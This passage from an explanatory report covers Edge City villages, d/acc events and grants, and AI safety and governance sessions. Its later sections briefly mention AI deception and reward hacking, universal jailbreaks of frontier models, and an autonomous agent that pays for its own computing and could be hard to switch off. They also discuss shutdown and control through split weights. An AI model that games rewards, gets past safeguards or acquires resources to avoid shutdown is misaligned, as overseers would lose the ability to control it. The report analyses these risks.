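At those sizes, $200,000 would pay for five to ten development grants, or 13 to 40 micro grants. That is enough to build a prototype air sensor or test security software, but not to install either in many buildings. It would still be a serious commitment for Edge City, about a fifth of what its nonprofit spent on villages between April and December 2024.

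It remains unclear whether Edge City has paid any of the grants, and to whom. The source of the $200,000 is also unknown.

Edge City was quicker to name the recipients of a smaller scheme, Inflection Grants, which gives $2,000 to people under 25. The village announced the first five on 26 June 2025, within days of closing. They worked on health, climate, biotech and materials. Edge Esmeralda's *Announcing Our First Inflection Grantees* adds that the organizers were preparing grants of computing power with Prime Intellect, a decentralized-AI company that Weisser co-founded. The grants support young builders, but none of the five recipients' fields is specific to d/acc.

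At the same village, Protocol Labs advertised a pitch day at its Neurotech Summit with awards of $10,000 to $500,000. A $500,000 award would be more than twice the entire initial SHIFT fund.

### Patagonia and the 2026 village

No d/acc track is known to have run at an Edge City village after June 2025. The month in Patagonia that autumn included residencies on related subjects. One of its hosts, human.tech, promised governance and design sessions alongside "leading voices in decentralized governance". Argentina Onchain spent two weeks on uses of blockchains in Argentina's companies, government and charities, and 66 people attended, according to its event page. Both residencies related to decentralization, but neither was billed as a programme on defensive technology.

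Buterin was due to lead a d/acc day in Buenos Aires on 19 November, four days after the Patagonia village closed. The event, d/acc Day (2025), was part of the Ethereum conference Devconnect at the La Rural exhibition centre. Its organizers said he had hosted such days "across the world" over the previous year. Buterin was also on the closing panel of an earlier d/acc Day at the ETHTaipei conference, which had about a dozen other speakers, many of them from Taiwan.

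The best evidence of repeated d/acc events therefore comes from Ethereum conferences. In both 2024 and 2025, Edge City held its autumn village in the same country as a major Ethereum conference, and the village closed days before a day devoted to d/acc there. The 2024 village in Thailand also had its own d/acc week. No d/acc events have been reported at the 2025 village in Argentina, where that year's d/acc day was held in Buenos Aires.

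The newsletter NS Nodes reported that the organizers of the 2026 village in Healdsburg expected more than 800 people from over 90 countries. Personal AI agents were to help attendees find sessions, arrange dinners and take part in community decisions, as part of an experiment whose researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance. It is unclear whether d/acc was on that year's programme.

### Who came back, and who knows whom

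Smilek and de Kerhuelvez had both been involved with Edge City before d/acc Week. In Chiang Mai they led a residency for Feÿtopia, a group of artists, entrepreneurs and technologists who normally live in a French château, and they were on the programme for the opening week. But Alt+’24 had a different lead organizer, who went by the name LoBa. Edge City scheduled the two d/acc weeks seven months apart.

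Other subjects had more continuity. Mike Johnson was on the consciousness programme in both Chiang Mai and Healdsburg, Venkatesh Rao and Tim Beiko returned with Protocol Worlds, and Vaughn McKenzie-Landell of Butter was involved in Governance Games in Thailand before Butter ran it again in California. Since it was normal for subjects to return at Edge City, the second d/acc week is only weak evidence that d/acc was especially important to the villages.

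The personal ties are stronger. Leger worked with Buterin on Zuzalu, and Buterin thanks her in his January 2025 essay on d/acc. Benet was on the programme in Chiang Mai and spoke at Discovery Day. His company hosted the Neurotech Summit in Healdsburg.

Edge City promotes Edge Esmeralda with endorsements from Buterin and Benet. Buterin praises the mix of ages and of "technical and non-technical" people, while Benet credits Edge City with speeding up progress in cryptography, neurotech and longevity. Organizers chose these flattering quotations for a page that sells tickets, and neither man describes the villages as a place where d/acc developed. An early, incomplete list of speakers and attendees for 2025 does not include Buterin.

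The same circle includes other organizations, such as the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on emerging technology. Its *November 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes a workshop at the Chiang Mai village and a talk at Discovery Day. The villages clearly helped people interested in d/acc to meet, but many of these people could also meet elsewhere, often within the same fortnight.

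### What continued afterwards

Sculti and colleagues published their review three weeks after d/acc Week ended, and they do not name any project that began there. A project might take longer than that to appear. SHIFT Grants, which were open that August, are the clearest sign that Edge City meant the work to continue.

The idea did reach another pop-up community, the Swiss project Zuitzerland. Speakers from Zuitzerland were due to talk about d/acc on the opening day of Alt+'24 in Chiang Mai, so they had presumably taken up the idea before they arrived. By July 2025, the Ethereum Foundation had funded a Zuitzerland residency with d/acc among its themes. In the same list of awards, the foundation describes Edge City's villages as places for experiments in technology, science and social innovation, without mentioning d/acc.

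Others came to d/acc by reading about it. After Buterin's January 2025 essay, Hunter and Sam, the hosts of In The Clouds, started what they believed was the first d/acc podcast. They say his original essay inspired them, and they spent their first episode going through the new one.

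## AI safety and AI governance sessions at the villages

People at Zuzalu had vastly different views on how soon advanced AI would arrive, according to Buterin's caption for a chart of their timelines. The chart appears in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025), a translated edition of his second d/acc essay. He does not say how many people answered, or whether they were predicting human-level AI or superintelligence.

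The respondents were presumably residents, most of whom came from the Ethereum, longevity and rationalist communities. The chart is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers expected, and it is more than three years old. But it suggests that people with many shared interests could live together for weeks and still disagree widely. Buterin uses it to introduce a question worth asking even without the chart, which is what regulations he would support in the worst case, with extreme risks and a timeline as short as five years.

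### A hackathon on AI safety

The clearest example of AI safety work at an Edge City village is a one-day hackathon that Dhruv Sumathi and Shon Pan hosted at Edge Esmeralda for about 40 participants. They describe the plan in *Defeating the Intelligence Curse Hackathon*. The hackathon probably took place in 2025 or 2026, since the essays that inspired it came out in spring 2025.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who wrote those essays, were among the speakers. Their "intelligence curse" is modelled on the resource curse, in which a government that lives on oil revenue needs its taxpayers less and often treats them worse. If AI did most of the work, governments and companies might have equally little reason to look after people.

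Sumathi and Pan also credited d/acc. They wanted participants to build technology that makes people more capable, protects them from biological, cyber and psychological threats, and spreads the benefits of AI quickly. After a talk and a panel on the future of AI safety, participants had six hours to build online defences, governance tools or demonstrations of a "threat model", a specific account of how an attack would happen. The prizes were $1,800, $500 and $200, but the winners are not public.

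Threat models are useful safety work because defenders need to know what to defend against. Six hours is long enough to demonstrate an attack, but probably not to build a reliable defence.

### Truth-Seeking AI

The Cosmos Institute's track in the first week of Edge Esmeralda 2025 was closer to philosophy. According to Edge Esmeralda's *Week 1*, Brendan McCord and Avantika Mehra planned three hours of sessions each morning from 26 to 29 May. Participants were to study theories of knowledge, from Socratic dialogue to Karl Popper's view that scientific claims must be open to refutation. On the last afternoon, they would apply these ideas in a four-hour hackathon to build tools that support human judgment and critical reasoning.

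Sculti and colleagues reported afterwards that the track also dealt with autonomy and public institutions, but did not describe anything from the hackathon. That August, Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* (2025) listed 27 builders whom the institute and the free-speech organization FIRE were funding. It is unclear whether any of the builders' projects began in Healdsburg.

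The track could arguably count as safety work, because an AI that encourages people to question its answers might make manipulation harder. But the track's plan did not include testing models for dangerous abilities or finding ways to control them.

### The Cybernetic Society Summit

The summit took place on Sunday 15 June 2025. Edge City's *Cybernetic Society Summit* gives an attendance of 309, which may be a count of registrations. Edge City organized the summit with the investors cyber•Fund and Blockchain Builders, and with Gensyn, a company that builds a network for running machine learning on many separate computers.

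The organizers asked what people must build now so that powerful AI works for everyone. Most of the schedule dealt with building the technology, including talks on robots in cities, recent uses of reinforcement learning, and how cryptocurrency could help AI agents coordinate. Jeff Amico and Gabriel Andrade of Gensyn had a 40-minute session titled "Why Decentralized AI wins".

Only one of the 13 talks after the opening remarks had "alignment" in its title. This was "Full Stack Alignment", a 20-minute talk by Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute, a former OpenAI researcher. The institute uses the phrase to mean aligning both AI systems and institutions with what people value. This is relevant to d/acc because an AI that obeys a harmful institution is still dangerous.

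The summit in Healdsburg was mainly a decentralized-AI event, with one talk on aligning AI with human values. In December 2025, more than 300 researchers spent two days on alignment at a specialist workshop of about the same size, which the research organization FAR.AI describes in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*. The opening talk covered deception by AI models and "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers intended.

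### The fellows and the solar data centre

Edge Esmeralda (2025) introduced two fellows interested in AI governance. Jason Hausenloy, a student and a researcher at the AI Futures Project and the Center for AI Safety, was writing about how the United States could deter other countries from developing dangerous AI. He was also studying how cyber-weapons fit into deterrence and how to keep governments working for their citizens after automation. This work relies on state power more than d/acc usually does.

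Alex DeNuzzo planned to debate AI governance while building a "legally autonomous" AI agent. The agent would own property, pay taxes, and cease to exist if it couldn't pay for its computing. This would be an interesting test of the law, but it would also give an AI its own resources, which people worried about losing control of AI usually want to avoid.

Sculti and colleagues do not report any results from either fellow's work on AI governance.

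The solar data centre had little to do with AI safety. Ben James (benbyfax) writes in *We built a solar data center on a farm* that it was meant to show a quick, clean and cheap way to power computing. His team borrowed two graphics processors and three battery systems, inherited 20 surplus solar panels, and put the equipment in a tent made for growing plants, which could shed 700 watts of heat. One RTX 4090, a graphics card sold to gamers, ran open models from Meta and DeepSeek for anyone in the village.

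### The other villages

Sessions on AI safety are harder to find elsewhere. The last day of *Alt+’24* (2024), the d/acc week in Thailand, was titled "d/acc.alignment". This could have meant AI alignment or agreement among the participants, who were due to discuss the week's outcomes. The week before, GG (2024) had planned a residency on prediction markets and their uses beyond politics. *Edge Patagonia Week 2* (0xmakereth, 2025) covers meditation, breathwork and collective intelligence.

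The 2026 village in Healdsburg had a week for governance and AI. In *edge city recap*, fazexpoint (2026) describes paying $800 to attend it and meeting someone who was building a cryptographic form of liquid democracy, in which people can vote directly or delegate their vote to someone they trust. Another resident was working on AI agents that match people according to what they want. fazexpoint also took up coding with AI. The post does not mention a session on AI safety, but it is short and mostly about friendships, so this is only weak evidence that there were none.

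Later that month, ClawCon (2026) offered eight five-minute demonstrations of personal AI agents. Anyone could apply to show anything. Agents that act for people raise security questions, but a demo day counts as safety work only if someone addresses those questions. The six founders in Edge City's *Introducing the 2026 Inflection Fellows* (2026) worked on human-computer interaction, machine learning and healthcare.

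There is no public record of any village holding a session on evaluations, the tests that developers and governments use to look for dangerous abilities in AI models. People with relevant experience came for other reasons, including Emmett Shear, who runs the alignment company Softmax and was on the 2025 programme for Consciousness Week.

### How decentralization might reduce AI risk

The simplest argument is that decentralization keeps power from concentrating. Edge City and the summit's other organizers wanted to design the foundations of a society with AI before "monopolies" could lock them in. Gensyn proposes running machine learning on every capable device, without anyone needing permission. If this worked well, a company or government would find it much harder to cut its critics off from AI.

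It would do little to prevent misuse, since attackers would not need permission either. It also would not change an AI's goals. Buterin thinks decentralization without defence does not address humanity losing power to AI.

A second argument is that cryptography could make more medical data available for research. Buterin points out that people often share information only if they trust that others will use it for a particular purpose, and cryptography could give them that assurance. The summit's programme included privacy-preserving AI and "data sovereignty", or people's control over their own data.

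Privacy would also make it harder for a small elite to watch everyone, and for criminals to target individuals with scams. But someone planning an attack would get the same privacy. The main benefit against an AI with its own goals is that it would have less information about the people it might try to manipulate. Cryptography can prove which program processed someone's data, but not that the program is benign.

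McCord's track and Audrey Tang's talk suggest a third argument, that technology can strengthen human judgment. McCord was also scheduled to speak about the philosophical roots of decentralized AI at Prime Intellect's *Decentralized AI Day* in San Francisco.

Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister and now its ambassador-at-large for digital affairs, spoke with Kosters in Healdsburg in June 2025. They discussed digital democracy and Plurality, Tang's term for technology that helps people cooperate across their differences. The conversation was part of the cities track, and Sculti and colleagues do not mention AI in their account of it.

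A project called Harmonica tried a related idea in the village that month, using an AI to moderate written discussions that residents could join at different times. Harmonica also looked for shared views on human flourishing with tools such as Polis, which groups people by how they vote on each other's statements.

Better judgment could help a public recognize a power grab and agree on how to respond. It could also help people resist deception by other people or by AI. But someone who releases an engineered virus does not need to persuade anyone, and an AI far more capable than its audience might mislead even careful thinkers. When groups use AI tools such as Harmonica to improve their decisions, whoever controls the moderator could also influence what the group appears to believe.

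### A private AI network

The arguments about power and privacy come together in privacy-preserving AI on widely distributed hardware. Imagine a network of thousands of small machines like the one in James's tent:

1. A developer publishes a model's weights, and the owners of the machines install them.
2. A user encrypts a question, perhaps about an illness, and the network divides the work among the machines.
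3. The machines calculate an answer without being able to read the question. They also produce a proof that they ran the model the user chose.
4. The user alone can decrypt the answer.

Doing all this with encryption has been very slow for large models. Secure chips are faster, but then users have to trust the chips' manufacturer.

The network would offer real protection against a controlling elite, because no company could read the patient's question or close their account. But it would still depend on whoever trained the model. James's off-grid data centre used models from two large developers. The data centre was also tiny. A 100-megawatt data centre needs as much power as about 140,000 such tents, so even if the public owned many small machines, it could not easily compete with the largest companies in training new models.

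Misuse is a more serious problem, because the machines' owners could not distinguish a patient's question from a request for help with a weapon. In San Diego, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI warned that "We're only as safe as the least safe model", and that is a particular problem for a network that lets anyone run any model, including one without safeguards. Buterin's preferred remedy, making users legally liable for harm, would be hard to apply because the network hides what users asked and possibly who they are.

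The proof in the third step would show that the machines ran the right model, but it would not protect anyone from an AI with its own goals, because a dangerous model can run exactly as its developer published it. Such an AI might also rent computing power for itself. DeNuzzo's agent would stop when its money ran out, but an agent that earned more than it spent could keep going. On a network where nobody needs permission, it might be hard to find a person able to switch it off.

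The network would also weaken Buterin's soft pause, which relies on secure chips in industrial AI hardware and exempts consumer devices. During a pause, thousands of consumer cards like James's RTX 4090 could keep running models that had already been published. They would be much less useful for training a new frontier model, because machines in different places exchange data slowly, but better methods could reduce that disadvantage.

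### What proponents would reply

Buterin's main reply is that defences such as air filters would protect people no matter who controlled the AI. This is a good answer only if people have time to install the defences before an attack.

Supporters of open networks can also point out that central control does not reliably prevent misuse. Gleave told the San Diego workshop that within a week of testing frontier models, testers had found universal jailbreaks, which are general methods for getting around a model's safeguards. Still, a company that discovers a jailbreak can fix its service or block an account, while nobody can recall weights once they are published.

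A different design could keep some control without giving it all to one company. Buterin has called for splitting model weights. If several independent groups each held part of a model, they could stop it together in an emergency. To refuse dangerous requests, they would also need a way to check what users ask for, which would probably reduce users' privacy. They would be a small group with power over other people's AI, though with less power than a single owner would have. A network that accepts any device and any model has no such group to stop it.
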